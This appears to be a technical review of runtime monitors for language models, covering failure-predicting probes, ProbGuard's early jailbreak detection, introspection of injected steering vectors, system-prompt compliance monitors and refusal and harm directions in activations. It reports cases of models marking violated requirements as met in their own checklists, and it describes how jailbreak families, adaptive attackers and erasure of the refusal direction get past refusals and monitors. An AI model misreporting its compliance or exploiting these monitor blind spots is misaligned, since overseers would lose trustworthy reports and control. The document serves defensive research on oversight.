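The first two signals perform close to chance. The probe is clearly better, but Dong and colleagues still call it "far from being a reliable predictor". Given one prompt the model followed and one it did not, the probe ranks the followed prompt as riskier about a quarter of the time.

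When failures are rare, a larger share of the probe's alarms are false. Assume the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for failures and one for successes. At an AUROC of 0.757, a threshold that flags 10% of successes would then catch about 38% of failures. If the model breaks the rule on 50 of 1,000 queries, the probe would catch about 19 of them and raise 95 false alarms.

Even 0.76 may be optimistic, because the reported layers are the ones that worked best on the same 1,200 prompts. Some of the 25 rule types are also harder than others, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of rule, which wouldn't help a deployer with one fixed system prompt.

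These are format rules, not safety rules. A model that exceeds a word limit has usually miscounted, while a jailbroken model has done what the attacker asked. A signal that tracks task difficulty might reveal the miscount but not the jailbreak.

When code can check a rule, checking the answer is better than predicting whether it will pass. When the software accepted any answer that passed, Qwen3-4B with three tries did better than Llama-3.3-70B with one.

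### Stated confidence in stronger models

The near-chance result for stated confidence comes from two small models, which had to give their rating before writing an answer. Larger models do better on questions with a known answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being correct averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The average for the other models was 0.48, and 91% of their confidence ratings were multiples of 5%. Overconfidence grew as the questions got harder, so stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where a deployer most needs it.

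Even strong models can overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence ratings fell between 90 and 100, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold. Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more and were better calibrated.

Two standard measures summarise such errors. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A model that always states 98% and is right 82% of the time scores 0.173. If it always stated 82% instead, it would score 0.148. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The model that always states 98% has an ECE of 0.16.

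Training can remove most of this error. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut a model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed at about 35%. A deployer who cannot retrain the model can rescale its stated confidence using past queries with known outcomes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this for agents, whose stated confidence was useful for ranking tasks by likelihood of success but was consistently higher than their success rate. The correction needs checking after every model update, because newer models are not always better calibrated, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found with 15 models.

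All of these results concern a model's confidence that its answer is correct. A safety monitor would need the model's confidence about something else, such as whether the answer obeyed the system prompt. A jailbreak that gets a model to treat a forbidden request as permitted may also get it to report, with high confidence, that it followed the rules.

### Predicting success from the prompt's activations

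In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested probes like the one on IFEval++ more thoroughly, on mathematics and programming. They trained the probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether it would solve the problem. They compared the probes with classifiers given only the prompt's words or its length.

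One model, GPT-OSS-20B, has low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much it writes before answering. The table gives results on mathematics, where the model's final answer was the most common answer among five samples. The last four columns are AUROCs.

| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
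| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The model solved more problems when it reasoned more, but the linear probe got worse at predicting which ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues take the neural network's score of 0.76 to mean that the information is still there, in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

That may be too hopeful. Each AUROC in the table averages three test sets, and one of them, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems. At high reasoning the model solved 93.3% of these, so its AUROC there depends on just two failures. A larger test on almost 3,000 competition problems measured how well the predictions ranked problems by the model's success rate. The linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high, and the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. These results suggest that the decline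 is real and the recovery is not.

A plausible reason is that the prompt's activations come before long reasoning, during which the model can correct early mistakes or make new ones. Whether the model refuses may be more settled at the start, since Ri and colleagues could predict refusal well from the first reasoning token.

Reasoning length is not a good substitute. GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, including ones it solved reliably. The probes also predicted human difficulty much better than the model's own success, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64.

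Simple features of the prompt can account for much of a probe's score. On programming tasks, the best linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, but a classifier given only the prompt's words reached up to 0.86. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a stricter control. It predicts each activation value from the prompt's length, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on what remains. Monitors of this kind should use the same control, because otherwise they may measure little more than prompt length.

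Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which model should answer each problem. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. An AUROC of 0.7 can be good enough for choosing a model because a bad choice wastes some money or produces one wrong answer. They did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code, and safety rules differ more from either than mathematics does from code.

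### ProbGuard and the first ten tokens

A monitor has more information once the answer has begun. ProbGuard (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's next-token probabilities from the first few steps to estimate the chance that the finished answer will be unsafe.

The estimate needs a training target, and the researchers get one by sampling. They stop the model after k tokens, generate 16 different continuations from that point, and have a judge model called CalibEval label each one. The target is the share that are unsafe:

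C̃ₖ = (1/N) Σₙ J(Rₙ)

Here N is 16, Rₙ is the nth complete answer, and J is 1 if the judge labels it unsafe and 0 otherwise. If 4 of the 16 answers are unsafe, the target is 0.25. An ordinary guard model learns a single label for a text, which doesn't reflect that the same opening can lead to safe or unsafe answers.

ProbGuard is itself a language model, based on Qwen3-8B. At each step it receives a weighted average of the 50 most likely next tokens:

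zᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ eⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at step i, rescaled so that the 50 add up to 1, and eⱼ is the list of numbers that ProbGuard uses to represent that token. If the protected model wrote "I" but nearly wrote "Sure", both words contribute. ProbGuard needs no activations from the protected model, so one trained copy can monitor models of different designs, provided that the service returns enough token probabilities.

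#### How good the estimates are

Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods on three protected models and three prompt sets, ten tokens into the answer. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B on one prompt set. The Brier score here compares the predicted risk with the sampled share of unsafe continuations.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.014 | 0.025 |
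| ProbGuard given only the tokens actually written | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream, a guard model for unfinished answers | 0.115 | 0.098 |
| Stated confidence | 0.152 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.256 | 0.260 |
| Llama Guard 3, an ordinary guard model | 0.401 | 0.420 |

ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight. Averaged over the nine, its Brier score was 79.6% lower than that of the best alternative.

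A version of ProbGuard trained on the same targets but given only the written tokens did almost as well, as the second row of the table shows. Across the three protected models, adding the probabilities lowered the Brier score slightly each time but raised the ECE on two. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from training on sampled continuations, so deployers whose provider returns only text should still get most of the benefit.

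ProbGuard also had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained to predict the share of unsafe continuations, on prompts from the same three sources as the test. Most of the guard models were trained to label existing text, and their probabilities also have calibration problems.

#### Stopping jailbreaks early

For the defence test, the researchers ran six jailbreak methods against Qwen3-8B on 100 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks. Each monitor received ten tokens and could stop the answer there. The table shows the average attack success rate.

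| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| XGuard, another guard model | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard | 0.8% | 0.7% |

On AdvBench, 5 of 600 attempts succeeded with ProbGuard and 22 with Llama Guard 3. On HarmBench, the counts were 4 and 7, a difference that could easily be chance, and XGuard tied with ProbGuard.

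The main results do not include a false positive rate on harmless requests. Every request in the defence test was harmful, so a monitor that blocked everything would have had a 0% attack success rate. Huang and colleagues set each method's threshold to maximize F1 on separate data, which makes extreme blocking less likely. But until someone runs ProbGuard on ordinary traffic, we won't know how many harmless requests it blocks to achieve its low attack success rate.

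ProbGuard predicts what the protected system will do, so by itself it doesn't measure the effect of an intervention. To estimate the effect of a system prompt, a deployer could generate ten tokens with the prompt and ten without it, then compute the difference between ProbGuard's two risk estimates. If the estimates are accurate, the deployer wouldn't need to generate dozens of full answers. Huang and colleagues did not try this, and ten tokens might be too few for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

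### Asking a model whether someone has changed its activations

One could also ask a steered model whether it notices the steering. Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a word, he recorded the activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

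Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though their actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. False reports were much more common in some versions trained to avoid refusals and in the base models before any such training.

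The model's most common failure was not detecting the injection. Once, when injected with the vector for "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The vector had changed the model's answer even though the model reported nothing wrong.

The result also depends on telling the model what to look for. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. It said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept.

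#### What the reports respond to

Models seem to detect that something is odd more often than they can identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple".

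Some of the yes answers also came from a general tendency to say yes. At one setting where detection worked well, the steered model claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so the tendency doesn't explain all of its reports. The tendency does explain the reports of a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested that model at 40 combinations of layer and strength and found that steering made it as likely to say yes to factual questions whose answer is no as to report an injection. Asking a question that doesn't have a yes-or-no answer avoids this problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three small models identified, more often than chance, which of ten positions held an injected concept.

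*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) contains the most damaging result for runtime use. The researchers added trials that left the activations untouched but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models could not distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. In deployment, an odd system prompt or a strange user message could therefore trigger a false report of an injection. The clean record on control trials would not have revealed this, because those trials contained nothing odd.

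#### Training models to report better

Models may be able to report more than they do by default. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections. Removing the direction in its activations that produces refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Safety training seems to teach models to deny having internal states, which suppresses accurate reports along with false ones. A deployer who wants a safe model can hardly remove refusals, but training a single added vector also raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, without increasing false positives.

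Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to report steering. Their best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injected steering vectors, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, with no false positives on clean inputs. However, the skill was narrow. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B detected about 90% of vectors built from average differences, the type used in its training, but only 1% of those built by principal component analysis.

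The training also made the models less safe. The fine-tuned Qwen complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, compared with 1% before the training. All five models tested on factual questions became easier to steer into wrong answers, so a model that reports steering evidently does not use that information to resist it.

#### How much a report is worth at runtime

Suppose the steering code fails to run on 10 of 1,000 queries, and the deployer asks the model each time whether it detects an injection. At Opus 4.1's detection rate of 20%, the model answers "no" for about 792 of the 990 steered queries and all 10 unsteered ones. A "no" then raises the probability that steering failed from 1% to 1.2%. At a detection rate of 95.5%, a "no" would raise that probability to about 18%.

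Subtracting the activations at the steering layer shows exactly whether the vector was present, without fine-tuning the model or requiring an extra answer from it. Even a perfect self-report would confirm only that the vector was present, and none of these experiments asked a model whether the vector had improved its answer.

Self-reports are more useful when they concern the visible conversation, because the model can reread the request and its own answer. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues collected from Claude are of this kind. For reports about activations, the evidence supports using them as a research tool at most. All the Claude models that Lindsey tested are older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two most capable did best, so newer models may well notice more, but they would still need testing on prompts that are merely strange.

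## Checking whether the system prompt was followed

A system prompt states its rules in words, so a monitor can check each answer against them without access to the model's activations. Checking the answer is more reliable than predicting violations from the prompt alone. The probes tested on IFEval++ made such predictions only moderately well.

A model that obeys a rule might have done so even without the system prompt. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) screened out such rules when building a benchmark from real conversations. For each rule, they collected answers to 100 tasks without stating the rule, and kept it only if every judge model found that at least 70% of the answers broke it. A deployer can run the same test once for each line of a system prompt. If the model follows a rule without being told to, compliance in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the system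 prompt is working, although the rule may still matter under attack.

### Three stages at which a rule can be lost

Kariyappa and Suh divide obedience to the instruction hierarchy into three stages. The model has to find the instructions that apply, work out which take priority, and write its answer accordingly. They attribute each violation to the earliest stage that failed.

- **Identification:** the model's written reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
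- **Conflict resolution:** the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but overlooks the conflict or ranks them wrongly, for example by putting the user's latest request above the system prompt.
- **Realisation:** the reasoning reaches the right decision and the answer violates it. The model that revealed its access code, "noragrets", in pseudocode failed at this stage.

Identifying instructions is hard because the same text can be an instruction in one conversation and plain content in another. Suppose a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is only content to summarize. If the user tells the model to answer new emails, the same email becomes a request that conflicts with the system prompt. A filter that scans emails for suspicious wording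 would treat both cases the same way.

To see which stage fails most, Kariyappa and Suh took test conversations containing two instructions known to conflict and inserted zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two. They graded the answers with code and used a judge model to read the reasoning behind each violation. Such reasoning is useful evidence but an incomplete record of what the model computed.

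Where the failure occurred depended on the model and the task. On format rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved conflicts wrongly when the instructions were adjacent, and missed the system instruction more often as the distance between them grew. On safety rules, such as keeping a phrase secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at realisation, the step of carrying out the rule in its response. A reminder of the rule should help a model that missed it, but may do little for one whose reasoning already contains the rule.

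### Rules fade over a conversation

Compliance fell most sharply in the English-only test, where Gemma-4-31B-IT went from 61.7% with one unrelated exchange to zero with eight. The decline was slower in longer tests. Canaverde and colleagues gave 11 models a single rule at the start of 50-turn conversations, and accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. When they introduced three rules one after another, it fell by 63%. Replacing an old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to about its starting level, which suggests that distance from the rule matters as well as conversation length.

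Models seem to stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models debug a web application under eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 included a required incident number in every response, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 of the same conversations.

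Each rule in a system prompt needs its own check. A harmless marker added to the prompt would have kept appearing in Mistral's answers while the prohibition failed, so its presence would not have shown that the whole prompt still worked. The pattern did not appear in Gemma 4 31B. The models Gamage tested also read the rules from a policy file during the conversation, and models may follow rules in a real system prompt for longer.

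Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found that models could usually state a rule just before violating it. They copied each conversation at that point and asked the model in the copy to state the rule, which it did in 70 of 79 cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of the 79 violations, but the other models could still state the rule in 27 of the remaining 32. A monitor that asked the model to recite its rules would therefore miss most of these violations.

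### Why checking can be easier than complying

For the same conversations in the English-only test, Kariyappa and Suh also asked Gemma directly whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction and whether its own response had violated one. Gemma answered both questions almost perfectly at every length, including the length at which it never followed the rule.

A likely reason is that the question directs the model back to the system instructions, comes last in the conversation, and needs only a yes or no. When the model is answering the user, the last thing in the conversation is a request for French, and nothing directs the model to the older rule. In the main experiments on format rules, a fixed message telling the model to follow the hierarchy cut violations sharply even though it didn't mention the particular rule, which supports this explanation.

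Every conversation in the demonstration contained a conflict, and the researchers showed the model a reply format with the value "true" already filled in, so a model inclined to say yes would have scored perfectly on the question about the user's message. The main experiments rule out this bias for Gemma, because they included 541 conversations without a conflict and the input monitor gave a false warning in only one of them.

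Some rules are no easier to check than to follow. Zhu and Yuan tested six models on numerical rules after 50 turns. The models could always state the rule, but 5 of 24 answers broke it, and all five violations involved counting something within the answer. A model that miscounts its sentences while writing may well miscount them again while reviewing.

### The input monitor and the output monitor

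Kariyappa and Suh turned these two questions into monitors that use the same model as the one they protect and need no training.

The parallel input monitor works alongside the main answer:

1. The model starts its answer as usual.
2. A second run of the model reads the same conversation and reports whether the latest user message or tool output conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.
3. If it reports no conflict, the software uses the original answer.
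4. If it reports a conflict, the software discards the answer, inserts a warning after the problematic message and starts again. The warning describes the kind of rule to follow and the kind of request to ignore, without quoting any secrets.

The sequential output monitor waits for a complete draft:

1. The model writes its answer, and the software holds it back.
2. The model reviews the draft and reports whether it violates a higher-priority instruction.
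3. If it does, the review names the rule and suggests a change.
4. The model edits the draft accordingly, keeping as much of it as possible.

On conflict-free requests to Gemma, the median response time was 46.8 seconds with no monitor, 54.8 seconds with the input monitor (17% longer) and 69.4 seconds with the output monitor (48% longer). Requests that trigger either monitor take even longer because the model has to write again.

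The output monitor reduced violations of format rules by 81% to 99% on Gemma-4-31B-IT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The input monitor helped less, but more than the generic reminder. Both monitors also cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma from an already low 3.69% to zero in AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in tool outputs.

The table shows how often each monitor detected a conflicting request and how often it flagged a conversation that had no conflict.

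| Model and type of rule | Input monitor: conflicts found | Input monitor: spurious warnings | Output monitor: conflicts found | Output monitor: spurious warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, format | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude, format | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3, format | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude, safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
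| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

For the output monitor, these figures measure whether the review noticed a conflict in the user's request. They do not measure how often it noticed a violation in the draft, which determines whether the model rewrites the draft.

If 20 of 1,000 real messages conflict with a format rule, the input monitor on Claude would flag nearly all 20 and about 120 others. On Gemma, it would flag the 20 and about two others. A false alarm triggers a second attempt at the answer rather than blocking the user, so a deployer can tolerate more of them than with a classifier that refuses outright. On Gemma, the share of conflict-free requests answered correctly fell by about half a percentage point with the input monitor and less with the output monitor. Kariyappa and Suh do not give that figure for Claude, where extra warnings could do more damage.

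### Missed detection and failed repair

Both monitors did worse against an attacker who adapts. Kariyappa and Suh had another model rewrite each attack up to eight times. After each attempt, that model saw the defended model's answer and whether the attack had worked. The input monitor cut successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3. The output monitor cut them by 49% and 30%. Both gave smaller improvements on Claude.

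The input monitor flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, so the model received a warning but broke the rule anyway. The output monitor flagged a much smaller share because it misclassified many of the violating drafts as compliant.

When the repair fails after a correct flag, the software could still use the flag to withhold the answer or pass the conversation to a person. Doing this for every flag would also block many good answers, because the input monitor flags conflicting requests that the model may have handled correctly. Checking the new answer before releasing it would be more selective, but the input monitor does not do this. If the output monitor accepts a violating draft, there is no flag to act on, and catching the draft takes a better reviewer or a different kind of check.

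On the safety rules, many of Claude's remaining failures were refusals that quoted the protected phrase, such as "I can't reveal the code noragrets." The review often passed these drafts, probably because they look like refusals. A text search would catch every exact copy of the phrase, but not one written backwards or encoded.

### When naming the broken rule is not enough

Models generally correct their answers better when told which rule they broke than when told only that the answer failed. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. When told which rule each answer broke, GPT-4.1 corrected all nine in fewer than five attempts. When told only that the answer had failed, it did not correct three of the nine within 15 attempts.

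This didn't carry over well to longer work in which the user keeps asking for changes. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight fixed requirements each. The system prompt told the model to track the requirements in the user's brief and refuse any refinement that would break one. Over six turns, a simulated user asked for a more novel proposal, a stronger design and an extra component.

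In one run, the brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposal used a limit of 1,000 from the first turn. The model gave the correct figure of 10,000 when asked after the fifth turn to repeat the requirements. Its final proposal still used 1,000, and the checklist at the end marked that requirement as met.

The model's own final checklist of requirements was useless as a monitor in the 282 cases Kruthof examined, where a proposal departed from a requirement. The checklist listed the requirement in 229 of these cases, marked it as satisfied in 223, and never flagged a departure.

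Across the seven models, the share of runs in which the model could restate the requirements but did not fully keep them ranged from 7.9% to 93.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4. These figures overstate the problem because they include runs in which the proposal only stretched a requirement. With Opus as the judge, 91% of the affected runs contained a stretched or ambiguous requirement and no clear violation.

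Kruthof then added a monitor. After each of the first five turns, GPT-5.4-mini checked every requirement, and the software inserted a warning naming any that the proposal clearly violated.

| Model | Restated but not fully kept, no monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 57.9% |

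Only Flash-Lite improved by more than chance could explain, though about 38 monitored runs per model may be too few to detect moderate improvements in the others. Average adherence scores rose for Claude, from 2.42 to 2.89 out of 4, and for Llama, from 2.71 to 2.95, so the warnings may have made some departures less serious without removing them.

The timing of the warning may explain why these results are so much weaker than Kariyappa and Suh's. Their software replaces the bad answer at once. In Kruthof's experiment, the flawed proposal stays in the conversation, and the user's next message asks the model to build on it. The measure was also stricter than the monitor. It counted stretched requirements as well, while the monitor warned only about clear violations.

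Zhu and Yuan had more success with simpler rules, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. After a violation, restating the rule restored full compliance in 53% of 47 cases for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 75% of 12 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a separate test where the user had replaced a rule, an outdated reminder made models follow the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the list of active rules removed the problem.

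### Rules that ordinary code can check

When code can test a rule, the check is fast and returns the same result every time. Su and colleagues measured how much checking with code helps on 820 answers to writing tasks, 429 of which broke at least one rule. All three methods in the table use GPT-4.1.

| Method | Violating answers passed (of 429) | Compliant answers rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
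| One judge prompt for the whole instruction | 347 | 2 |
| A separate judge prompt for each rule | 81 | 49 |
| Code where possible, a judge for the other rules | 23 | 18 |

The single judge passed 81% of the violating answers. The researchers observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. Asking about each rule separately removed most of these errors, and code removed most of the rest.

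In this system GPT-4.1 also wrote the code, which caused new errors. All 23 violating answers that still passed did so because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checker. The smaller GPT-4o-mini often chose the wrong kind of check, such as searching for the word "education" to test whether a text was about education, and did worse overall than a plain judge. A deployer has one fixed system prompt, so a person can write and test the checks in advance and have the software run them on the original answer.

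| Rule | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Never output the access code | Search for the exact string | Encoded or translated copies |
| Use at most 100 words | Count the words | Very little |
| Reply in JSON, a structured data format | Parse the answer | Wrong content in the right format |
| Answer only in English | Language-identification software | Very short or mixed-language answers |
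| Keep a positive tone | Judge model | Borderline cases |
| Never recommend a drug unsuited to the patient's condition | Judge with medical knowledge | Anything the judge does not know |

Code is often well suited to checking rules about an agent's actions, because each tool call has named fields that software can read. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that must close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the code lists the first two as the ones to close.

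Turning a written policy into code can introduce errors, however. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts rules from a policy and code then blocks any tool call that breaks them. The extracted rules had defects, and without one of the system's checks on them, between 2.1% and 14.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the test suite. Strict blocking can also stop useful work, with a loss of 5 percentage points on travel tasks, which could be chance, and 76 points on Slack tasks.

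Many rules are hard to check with code. Kruthof could write code for 104 of the 234 requirements in the research briefs, mostly those that included a number. Where the code found a value to test, its verdict matched a judge model's 96.3% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.16. Violations were rare, so most matches were on satisfied requirements, and the two methods seldom flagged the same requirement as violated.

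### Rules that need a judge

The deployer needs a judge model to check rules about tone, topic and most questions of meaning. Canaverde and colleagues tested four judges on answers that other models had written to obey or break a rule. When checking one rule at a time, the judges caught more than 98% of the violations but wrongly rejected 9% to 15% of the compliant answers. GPT-oss-120B, the judge they chose, wrongly rejected 11.5%. If a model breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 answers, this judge would catch about 49 of the violations and raise about 109 false alarms. It would probably catch fewer real violations, which are likely to be subtler than deliberate ones.

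Judges do less well on rules about content. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents in which each section had its own rules, such as explaining how a sports championship began. The judge compared each rule only with the section it applied to, so it had much less text to search, but its F1 against human labels was still only 0.73.

A judge model can also be too lenient. Of 486 requirements that both people and a judge checked, Kruthof's volunteers marked 61 as stretched or violated, including 27 outright violations. The judge marked 26 as stretched and none as violated. Part of the gap may arise because the judge read the whole final message, including a checklist in which the tested model declared its own compliance, while the volunteers read the proposal without that checklist. A deployer who uses a judge should remove such declarations from the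 answer before the judge reads it.

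## Reading refusal and harm from activations

A monitor with access to a model's activations can look for signs that a request is harmful and signs that the model is about to refuse. If it finds signs of harm but not of refusal, trained refusal has probably failed on that query. This helps because trained refusal, unlike a system prompt, has no written rules to check an answer against, and most deployers have no copy of the model without refusal training for comparison.

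### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and traced refusal in each model to one direction in its activations. They computed this direction, r, like a steering vector, by subtracting the average activation over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones.

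The activations came from the template tokens, which chat software adds after the user's message to mark where the model's turn begins. Each combination of layer and template token gives its own version of r, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate instructions.

They then erased r by subtracting each activation's component along it, at every layer and token. Afterward, the models complied with many harmful requests, although they had refused nearly all of them before. Adding r at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

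A monitor needs almost no computation to measure how far a query's activation lies along r, but it is less clear what the measurement means. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so r could represent harm in the request, an upcoming refusal, or both.

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed an activation direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions were distinct. Those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of the directions had a similar effect on behaviour, which suggests that they share an underlying component. A monitor built only from safety refusals could still misclassify the other kinds.

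### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues added cases where the model accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones, to separate harm from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token. They chose these positions because models refused much less often without the template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

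Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harm, with accepted harmful requests close to refused harmful ones. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, with accepted harmful requests close to accepted harmless ones. In Llama 2, the harm direction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

The researchers then asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The models answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harm direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a request to make a bomb, the models answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", as if the request were harmless. The refusal direction therefore seems to favour words of refusal whatever the question. In the online discussion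 of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that saying "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may indeed work in this shallow way.

The directions for harm and refusal are easier to tell apart at some layers than at others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. They found the same pattern in five model families. A monitor that reads only a middle layer may therefore be unable to tell harm from refusal.

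### An alarm for harm without refusal

With separate readings for harm and refusal, a monitor can sort queries into four groups.

| | Refusal signal high | Refusal signal low |
|---|---|---|
| Harm signal high | The model will probably refuse a harmful request | Alarm: the model may be about to comply with a harmful request |
| Harm signal low | Possible refusal of a harmless request | An ordinary request, or an attack that hides the harm |

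*AEGIS* (2026) gives direct evidence for the alarm case in models that take spoken input. When audio jailbreaks succeeded, a probe on the middle and deep layers could still distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, but the probability of words that begin a refusal stayed near zero at every layer.

Some attacks do not leave this pattern in the prompt. Chua and colleagues measured both signals for successful jailbreaks from three families. Persona framing lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, so it would trigger the alarm. Semantic rewriting lowered the harm signal and raised the refusal signal, yet the model complied. Code obfuscation lowered both, which made the prompts look much like harmless ones. An alarm that reads only the prompt would miss typical attacks from the last two families.

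The harm signal returns once the model starts answering. In the first 32 tokens of the answers, Chua and colleagues found strong harm signals for persona framing and semantic rewriting, and a moderate one for code obfuscation. A monitor should therefore keep reading activations during the answer, and the software could hold back the first few dozen tokens until the monitor has checked them.

The refusal signal is less useful at this stage. It also rose during harmful answers to prompts that used persona framing or semantic rewriting, but too late to change the outcome. An alarm that required a low refusal signal would therefore not go off while the model complied. A safer alarm would combine the harm signal with a check of whether the text so far is a refusal.

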